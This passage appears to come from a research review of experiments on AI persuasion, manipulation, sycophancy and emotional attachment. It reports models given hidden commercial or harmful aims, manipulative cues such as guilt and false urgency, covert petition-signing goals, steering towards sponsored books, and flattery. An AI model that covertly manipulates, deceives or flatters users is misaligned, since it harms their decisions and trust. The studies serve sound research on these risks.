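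The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. Under explicit steering, they told the model to pursue its goal using specific manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, they gave the model the goal without telling it to use the cues, and told it not to deceive anyone. In the control group, people turned over cards with short arguments for one side. The experiments therefore compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading, and had no group that received neither.

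The main measures of belief depended on where the participant started. People who were neutral or already on the model's side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People on the other side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. The researchers then offered everybody a chance to act, with and without money at stake. The published counts give the following shares:

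| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
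| Finance: invested a bonus in their plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed beliefs about investments most. It also changed beliefs about policy, but on health it did little better than the cards, and sometimes worse without the manipulative cues. Actions changed less than beliefs. Conversations significantly increased how many people signed petitions and how many invested their bonus, but not how many donated, asked for an adviser or paid for a supplement.

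These differences between topics do not necessarily mean that people are more gullible about money than health. The health cards looked like reviews by earlier users and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to improve on them. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on supplements, possibly because its safety training made it cautious about medical topics.

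The comparison between countries is harder to interpret. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to act on policy and health questions, although fewer of them strengthened their views. But Akbulut and colleagues combined the people who talked to the model with the people who read the cards, so the result shows that participants in India responded differently to the experiment as a whole. It doesn't show whether the model influenced them more or less. It is still a good reason not to assume that the results of a test on Americans apply everywhere.

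### Why more cues did not mean more influence

In the policy conversations, another language model checked each of Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on outsiders, doubts cast on the person's surroundings, doubts cast on their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. At the lower rate, if the cues were spread randomly across replies, about 37% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one, even though nobody had asked for them.

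The cue counts are rough because the automatic judge, though about 95% accurate on clear examples, agreed with people on only 57% of difficult ones. Explicit steering still clearly produced far more cues than non-explicit steering, but it did not have a larger effect on opinions and actions on policy.

The most likely reason is that the model was already making a case, and the cues were added to it. Both versions had a goal and could give reasons for it, and the political experiments suggest that much of the persuasion comes from facts and arguments. A guilt trip also takes up space that another argument could have filled.

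Different cues may also have opposite effects. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's goal, while people whose conversations contained attacks on outsiders or doubts about their surroundings were more likely to. A model that uses more of every cue might therefore be no more effective overall. But these are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. Gemini may have used guilt because the person was already resisting. Researchers would have to assign individual cues at random to find out what effect each one has.

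Health looks like an exception, because 55% of people changed sides under explicit steering and only 41% under non-explicit steering. The cues may not explain this difference, however. Participants also rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable about health (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8), so its instructions may just have made it a livelier adviser. The researchers did not count cues in the health conversations, so they cannot check whether the cues were responsible.

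### Hidden aims in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discuss it with GPT-4o. For some participants, the model was given a hidden harmful aim, such as promoting commercial products or making the user more dependent on it, while for others it had a hidden beneficial aim or no hidden aim. The versions with a hidden aim could use manipulative tactics from a changing list, including flattery, shame and fear of missing out, but didn't have to.

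Participants rated a related statement before and after the conversation, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky. Their ratings changed by nearly 16 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked to the neutral versions, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. Giving the model a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief, which is a better indication of that effect. If 30% of people would have moved that way without it, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 46%.

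Whether the shift was harmful depends on the statement. One statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, which a sensible person might come to believe for good reasons. Most people would worry more about a chatbot that talked them into risky investments.

Shen and colleagues then ran existing tools for detecting manipulation on the conversations. The tools' scores had almost no connection with how much people's beliefs changed, apart from a weak correlation of 0.14 for a general rating of persuasiveness. This seems to agree with the Google DeepMind result, but it is not a strict test of whether manipulation works, because the analysis used the size of the change and ignored its direction. A person who moved away from the model's advice counted the same as one who moved toward it.

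Better support comes from an experiment by Sahand Sabour and others (2025), which Shen and colleagues summarise. In that experiment, a model with only a hidden objective moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices almost as effectively as one that also used explicit psychological strategies. If that is right, an auditor who searches transcripts for guilt trips could miss a chatbot that gives calm, well-phrased advice that serves an advertiser.

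### Trust in an assistant that is often wrong

People might protect themselves by noticing that an assistant keeps giving bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

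In the third experiment, 420 students took part and the fifth question was always one they had answered correctly and with great confidence. The model therefore had to talk them out of the truth. The table shows how often it succeeded:

| What people learned after each question | Model that had always been right | Model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 67% | 21% |
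| Nothing | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad adviser only when they found out the correct answers. Otherwise, they trusted it about as much as the good one (the difference between 38% and 48% was not significant). In an earlier experiment, where the fifth question was one people were unsure about, the bad adviser persuaded 61% of them even though they had just seen it get the first four wrong.

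Jones and colleagues expected people to become more trusting as the assistant proved reliable, but trust began high and mainly fell. In the last experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers. High initial trust is a problem because chatbot users often don't get prompt feedback. Someone who asks about a diet or a career may wait months for the result, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

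Participants sometimes recognised a falsehood. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, they sided with the model in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had rejected several false answers trusted the model no less on the final question. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

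Some falsehoods are also hard to defend. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the solver must work out on which day it was half as big as on the tenth. The answer is the ninth day. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for the fifth, it conceded in 54% of conversations.

Across all four experiments, the truth had an advantage only when people were confident. When someone was 50% confident in their answer, the model was about equally likely to succeed whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more likely to succeed with the truth. This could explain why promotion and debunking had similar average effects in the conspiracy experiments, which accepted only people who were unsure. Confidence is a poor safeguard, though, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

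Even people who could tell that an adviser was unreliable were unsure why. Those advised by the model that was always wrong thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. A user who puts wrong answers down to honest mistakes may keep trusting the assistant on other subjects.

The participants earned nothing for correct answers and had no particular reason to care how fast a sourdough starter grows. They might have been more careful if the answers had affected their own money or health.

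### Consent, correction and invented stakes

Researchers cannot ethically test most of the harms people fear from a manipulative chatbot. They cannot leave participants believing a lie, so Costello and colleagues corrected every false claim within minutes and could not measure how long a false belief lasts or how people act on it. Shen and colleagues avoided subjects such as self-harm, and none of the four teams set out to recruit vulnerable people. Akbulut and colleagues used simulated users to prompt Gemini more aggressively than they could with human participants. Under explicit steering, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to these users, about twice the rate with people.

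Asking for consent can also put participants on their guard. The form in the conspiracy experiments warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and Jones and colleagues told people to think critically about their adviser. The Zurich team's accounts on Reddit gave no warning. A fraudster wouldn't give one either, so experiments with warnings may in this respect understate what a model could do.

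Most of the stakes in the Google DeepMind experiments were invented, including the charities, funds and supplements, but participants thought they were giving up or risking part of a real bonus of a few dollars. Their choices can show that a conversation affects what people do as well as what they say. They also allow a fair comparison between two versions of a model, but they can't show how many people would move their pension on a chatbot's advice.

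Invented products may also make persuasion easier. Participants couldn't have heard of an imaginary supplement or known anyone who had tried it, and the experiment's rules stopped them from leaving the page to look it up. Someone choosing a real pension has months to ask around. These differences could make the results too high, while the warnings and the short conversations could make them too low, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

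### False facts and emotional pressure

False facts and emotional pressure are different dangers, but they overlap when, for example, a false claim of urgency is used to frighten someone. For short conversations with a stranger, there is much stronger evidence that false facts work than that emotional pressure does. Invented evidence changed uncertain people's views about as much as accurate evidence did, while adding guilt and fear to a conversation about policy had no measurable effect.

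But guilt depends on a relationship. Most people can ignore a program they started using five minutes ago when it calls them selfish. They might find it harder to ignore an AI companion they have talked to every night for a year, which none of these experiments tested.

Pleasant tactics such as flattery may also work when unpleasant ones fail. Google DeepMind's list of eight cues does not include flattery, but Jones and colleagues found that it was the tactic most closely associated with success, even when they looked only at the model's first message and controlled for what the participant had said before it. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. Still, flattery is a more plausible risk than guilt for a chatbot whose training rewards approval.

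Misleading and manipulating people also call for different defences. A developer can tell a model to be truthful and a fact-checker can correct false claims, but neither will do much about a message that makes the reader feel ashamed by saying only true things. A warning that the message is manipulative might help with the shame, but it would do little for someone who believes an invented fact and sees nothing wrong with the conversation.

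## Experiments on what people do after a conversation

Most of the experiments so far ended with participants rating a statement. But a model can affect the world through people only if they act, and changing their opinions may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Several recent experiments have therefore measured what people did, or at least what they said they had done.

### Real petitions

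Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. The procedure had four steps:

1. Participants rated their support for one randomly chosen petition and for the organisation behind it.
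2. They exchanged messages with a model for about seven minutes. The model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. About one participant in five belonged to a control group, which discussed a neutral subject such as recycling.
3. They rated the petition and the organisation again.
4. They could sign the petition by entering their name and email address on a separate page, agreeing to receive updates and pressing a button.

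Participants could quit partway, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. The signatures were real, and the names and addresses went to the petition's own website.

A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). The second experiment used some newer models, but also different instructions and two new petitions, so the larger effect does not show that models had become more persuasive.

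The first experiment also measured other ways of helping the organisation, and the effects were smaller where helping took money or effort. People who had talked to a persuasive model gave about 8 pence more than the control group from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. In a tedious task where each click earned the organisation 3 pence, up to 100 clicks, they clicked only 2.3 more times than the control group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the team left out the petition on child poverty. But when participants could redirect the money they had raised to another charity without losing anything themselves, the conversation made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original organisation.

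The control group heard no case for the petition, so these figures include the effect of learning about it and being asked to sign. A leaflet or a volunteer might have achieved some of this. Hackenburg and colleagues found effects similar to or larger than those in earlier experiments, including some with canvassers and direct messages, although the earlier results varied widely. In the Google DeepMind experiments, where the petitions came from invented organisations and the control group read one-sided arguments, talking to a model raised signing by only 5 or 6 points.

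*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed how people behaved in a donation decision with money at stake, even though they preferred the AI's advice. The models in the petition study argued for a single act, which may partly explain why the results differed.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

In the second petition experiment, the team compared eight strategies for getting people to sign:

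| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | +23.7 pp |
| If-then plans | Settle when, where and how the person would act | +21.2 pp |
| Growing commitment | Move from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Emotion | Stir empathy and outrage with vivid images of injustice | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
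| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Regret | Have the person imagine regretting that they did nothing | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Impact | Show what one person's action achieves | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Facts about the issue | Give evidence that the cause is important and urgent | +16.2 pp |

All eight strategies worked, and the best was only 7.5 points ahead of the worst. Stirring outrage or fear of regret did no better than helping people make a plan, which fits the earlier finding that manipulative cues added little to a conversation about policy. Claude used the impact strategy to raise more money than professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest.

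Giving facts about the issue, the strategy that came last, was among the best at changing opinions. Similarly, in the first experiment, telling a model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other persuasive instructions. But signing rose by about 12 points with the information and 13 without it. In both experiments, opinions changed more in the conditions where people felt they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but signing showed no such relationship.

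Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the conditions that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero, but with so few conditions, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate correlation remains possible. The randomised comparison of instructions is better evidence that opinion and action respond to different things.

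A likely explanation is that the conversations affected different people in different ways. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing and other actions increased mostly among those who had rated their support at 6 or 7 out of 7. This second effect is mobilisation rather than persuasion, because someone who already opposes facial recognition has little to learn from another ten facts about it but may never have got round to signing anything. The analysis was exploratory, but a further check suggested that the pattern did not arise only because supporters had no room left on the rating scale.

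### Supporters as intermediaries

The people who signed acted as intermediaries for the models, which had a goal but could not sign a petition themselves. Across the two experiments, the models obtained more than 2,000 signatures that people would not otherwise have given. Most of these signers probably did not need to change their minds. To get something done through people, a model may only have to find those who already agree and give them an easy next step. Finding them may not be hard, because users tell chatbots what they think.

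Some defences against persuasion would therefore do little against mobilisation. Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful greatly weakened its case for conspiracy theories, but a model can help a supporter decide when to act without making any doubtful claims. Tests that measure opinions would also miss much of the effect, and could rank models or instructions in the wrong order. Most changes of opinion in the political experiments had faded within a month, but a signature still counts if the signer later loses interest.

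Mobilisation is not wrong in itself. Charities and political parties do it all the time, and a person who signs a petition they support has arguably been helped. But the models in this study concealed that they had been instructed to get signatures, so although people signed willingly, their consent was not fully informed.

A model that relies on existing supporters would also have a much smaller group to draw on for a plan to harm someone, unless it first changed people's minds. Plenty of people in Britain already want to protect trees or help disabled children, but far fewer would sympathise with such a plan.

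### Choosing a sponsored book

Sometimes people have no settled preference before they talk to a model, as when they are looking for something to read. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book from a large catalogue, to receive after the study. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, only slightly more people chose one (26.8%). When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

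Fewer than a quarter of the people in that last group noticed any bias. The result held across five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so better recommendations cannot explain the result.

Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant $1 instead of the book. Only about a third kept the book, and the share did not differ significantly between the search page and the persuasive chatbot. This may mean that people were as happy with the books the chatbot had pushed as with those they had found themselves. It also shows that they had little at stake, since most valued their choice at less than a dollar. The chatbot changed which book people took but did not make them noticeably more willing to give up money for it. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points.

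### Following personal advice

The main experiment on what people do in their own lives is a trial of personal advice that Luettgau and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute. Its 2,302 participants were broadly representative of the UK population, and about 95% returned two to three weeks after their conversation with GPT-4o. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies.

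People were somewhat less likely to follow advice on the gravest problems, but 62% still said they had followed it. They followed advice on moderately severe problems most often. The stakes of the recommended action (how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was) made no clear difference. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people do not become more cautious when more depends on the outcome. But the researchers could not assign serious problems at random, and most participants brought fairly low-stakes ones. People with grave problems may also have fewer options, which would make them readier to take any advice.

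Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. No other feature of the model's instructions made a reliable difference, including telling it to give concrete, actionable advice. Younger people, religious believers, experienced chatbot users and people who found the advice surprising were more likely to say they had followed it.

All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody checked whether participants had seen a doctor or spoken to their manager. People who knew that researchers would ask about the advice may have wanted to give a satisfying answer. "Following advice" can also mean anything from leaving a job to going to bed earlier one night, and some participants had probably already planned to do what was advised.

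The hobby group helps with part of this problem. If people tend to exaggerate, those who talked about hobbies presumably did too, and the 16-point difference removes the exaggeration that the groups share. But the chatbot also gave less advice in conversations about hobbies, so those participants had less to follow. The advice was also of a different kind, such as trying a new board game rather than confronting a partner. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how many people would have done the same after talking to a friend or thinking alone for 20 minutes. The 75.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many acts the chatbot caused, though it is good evidence that people are willing to act on a chatbot's advice.

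The team detected no lasting benefit from the advice. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but two to three weeks later the groups did not differ. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who ignored it, but this was equally true in the hobby group, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who follows advice or says they did. Between 6% and 8% of participants developed notable symptoms of depression or anxiety during the study, whichever kind of conversation they had.

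The trial was also safer than ordinary use because an automatic filter replaced any reply that looked harmful before the participant saw it. According to a later manual review, only 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, but without the filter they would have reached 22 people. The trial therefore measured participants' willingness to follow advice that was mostly sensible.

### Flattery and the person outside the conversation

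Bad personal advice can also harm someone who never used the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports the full results of the Stanford research on sycophancy. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or proposed 39% of the time, and the 11 models did so much more often. On the Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

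The study's headline figure of 49%, mentioned earlier, appears to be the average of three gaps in percentage points: 48 for general advice, 51 for the Reddit posts and 47 for the harmful acts. It cannot be an ordinary relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own past and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how the ratings of people who received flattery differed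 from those of people who received criticism:

| Experiment | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The smallest effects came from the most realistic experiment. People know much more about their own quarrels than about an imaginary one, and have usually had time to form a view of them. Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest change, though it came from one short conversation.

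These ratings measure intentions, and people often fail to make the apology they intend. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, which is a little closer to an action. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. But the imagined conflicts had no real recipient, so many of these apologies had no consequences for the writer.

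The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain their effect. Neither a warm tone nor whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply changed the result, even though they trusted the AI less. Similarly, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,800 people, found that a label above the chat changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

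The main objection to the *Science* study concerns its comparison group. The other model disapproved of the participant's behaviour, so the results do not show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the flattering model did not blame the other person more, and were no less able to see that person's side. This suggests that much of the gap in the *Science* study came from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues reply that participants often understood "neutral" answers as support, in which case a comparison with a neutral model would understate the harm.

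Including a group that talks to no chatbot avoids this difficulty. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did this in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as forecasting the stock market, choosing investments, or dividing money between oneself and somebody else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either immediately, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

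The ordinary chatbot flattered people and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. But its advice moved people away from that leaning, and those who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected the opposite. Even the extra-sycophantic chatbot did not push people further apart than having no conversation did. Conlon and Schwardmann think the information the chatbots gave outweighed their flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate.

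Both studies found that more flattery makes advice worse. They differ on whether flattering advice is worse than no advice, which only Conlon and Schwardmann tested. But dividing money in an experiment is unlike a quarrel with a sister. In a quarrel, the chatbot gets only the user's side and can offer few independent facts, so the benefit of its information is less likely to outweigh the harm of its flattery. The user's self-respect is also at stake. Flattery therefore plausibly does more damage in personal conflicts than in financial decisions, but nobody has shown that an ordinary chatbot leaves people less willing to apologise than they would be without it.

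Repeated flattery could also make people more willing to act on a chatbot's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks, and those who used a flattering version consistently reported stronger intentions to follow its advice.

### Advice to cheat

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), an older experiment, tested whether a machine could persuade people to be dishonest, rather than excuse what they had already done, as Cheng's flattering models did. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, a common test of honesty. A reported one was worth 50 pence and a reported six £3, although only one participant in ten received the money. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but honest reports from a large group should average 3.5.

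Before reporting, most of the 1,817 participants read a short piece of advice. Some of it came from people whom the researchers had asked to encourage either honesty or lying. The rest came from GPT-J, an early language model that the team had trained on those people's texts. When participants did not know who had written the advice, the average reports were:

| Advice | Written by GPT-J | Written by a person |
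|---|---|---|
| To report honestly | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| To lie | 4.59 | 4.58 |

People who read no advice reported an average roll of 3.98, above the 3.5 expected from honest reports, so they already cheated a little. Advice to lie increased cheating, and advice to be honest had no effect. The share of people reporting a six rose from 20.7% without advice to 32.4% after GPT-J's advice to lie. Since about a sixth of people actually roll a six, the share of the rest who falsely claimed one rose from about 5% to about 19%.

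Telling people that an AI had written the advice made no difference (the average was 4.61). Participants also assigned a little over a quarter of the responsibility for their report to the adviser, whether it was an AI or a human. Leib and colleagues suggest that people tempted to cheat want a justification, and that they can get one from a machine as well as from a person. That would explain why only the advice to cheat worked, since advice to be honest offers no excuse and nothing to gain. The effect also resembles mobilisation, because the advice led people to do something many were already inclined to do.

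The experiment used single texts of at most 100 words from a model far weaker than today's, so it provides little evidence of how far a modern chatbot could sway people in conversation. More recent work has examined the reverse case, where a person wants to cheat and has a machine do it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) reports that machines were far more likely than human agents to obey fully unethical instructions. People who use a machine therefore lose the check that a reluctant human helper sometimes provides.

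### Cheap acts and costly ones

All the acts that researchers could verify in these experiments had low stakes. Signing took about a minute, and lying about a die roll cost only the research budget money. Advice about real problems led to more serious acts, but the only evidence for those acts is what participants reported, and the filter had removed the most dangerous suggestions.

Conversations probably have smaller effects on acts that demand more of people. In the petition study, seven minutes of persuasion produced many signatures but hardly any extra clicking. Demanding acts also tend to take longer, which gives people time to reconsider or to mention them to someone who objects. If an act would harm another person, most people have moral objections as well as practical ones.

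However, a model could make a small request before a demanding one. Salespeople and campaigners have long known that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later. The strategy of growing commitment did well in the petition study, but there it led only to a signature, within a single conversation. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot could lead someone by small steps over several weeks to an act they would have refused at the start.

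Researchers could narrow the gap without harming anyone by having models ask participants for £50 of their own money, or a Saturday's work for a charity, and measuring how quickly compliance falls as the requests get larger. In the petition study, the stakes were no higher than a bonus of up to £4. But no ethics committee should approve an experiment to measure how many people a chatbot can persuade to hurt someone.

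## Experiments on attachment and mood over weeks

A study of a single conversation can test whether a chatbot improves someone's mood, but not whether the effect lasts until the next morning or still occurs after the twentieth conversation. Attachment takes time to form, and novelty wears off. Over several weeks, feelings also change for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as exams or the end of winter, so researchers have to measure feelings repeatedly, starting before the first conversation if possible, and compare people who use different chatbots, or none, over the same period.

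### Five levels of warmth

A relationship-seeking model shows personality, simulated feeling and interest in a bond with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how relationship-seeking they were. As a model writes, it represents the conversation internally as long lists of numbers. The team trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes replies warmer when added to those internal numbers and colder when subtracted. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model's behavior unchanged. Users cannot easily override a steering vector, whereas they can sometimes talk a model out of instructions in a system prompt.

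In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned the subject (emotional and personal matters, or UK policy) and whether the model had access to earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

The moderately warm version, at +0.5, was the most engaging and created the most attachment. The warmest version put people off, perhaps because displays of emotion and claims of lived experience seem wrong coming from a machine. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a setting of +0.28, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. Commercial chatbots may therefore be approaching the level that has the largest effect.

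The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100:

| Rating | Warm minus cold, average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The warm versions' lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change in the lead |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmth |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, slightly faster with warmth |
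| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |

The warm versions lost their lead because people tired of them and also grew to like the cold ones. Developers usually train models on judgements of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing, so they may be making chatbots warmer than users would want in the long run.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can enjoy cigarettes less every year and still crave them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants rated the model, and wanting by how sad they felt when conversations ended. With the warm versions, liking fell over the month while wanting rose.

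The researchers also grouped participants by how their ratings of liking and wanting the model had changed. Both ratings rose in 45% of people and fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the paper calls a signal of dependency forming. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this last group. When warmth was combined with emotional conversations, there was one more for every 11 people.

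The 23% is hard to interpret on its own, because random drift would put about a quarter of people in each group if the groups depend only on whether each rating went up or down. The comparison between versions is better evidence because the researchers assigned people to versions at random. It implies an increase of about 4 percentage points, or 9 with emotional conversations.

Sadness is also an imperfect measure of craving. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, and people can be sad to lose something without being dependent on it. Participants used the model on a schedule set by the study, so they had no chance to use it compulsively or neglect their work for it. Kirk and colleagues also point out a difference from drugs, where a higher dose usually deepens dependence. They think heavy use of the model is more likely to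 crowd out healthier activities.

Participants showed other signs of attachment, however. At the end of the month, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, although the team had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. A month with a warm version also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points and their belief that AI systems are conscious and have feelings by 4.9 points. A single conversation did not raise the intention to seek companionship. Most participants still rejected the belief that AI systems are conscious and have feelings. James, who tried to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, held an extreme form of it.

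This attachment did not come with better health. People felt slightly happier straight after talking to a warm version than a cold one (2.5 points), but the benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, users of warm and cold versions did not differ in their questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact or general wellbeing. People who had discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the model only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had not changed, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

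### Daily use and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). Neither the format nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

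In the first version of the paper, in March 2025, Fang and colleagues had reported that people who used a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same length of time. But the voices led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text. Adjusting for time spent can therefore undo the balance that random assignment creates, because a person who types for six minutes a day may differ in other ways from one who talks for six.

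The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely, dependent and sociable they were at the start. But participants chose how much to use it, from about one minute a day to nearly 28, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely on average.

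A better test is to change how much people use AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and enforced this with software that blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group socialized more in person. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. Two weeks later, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 71% of participants answered that survey.

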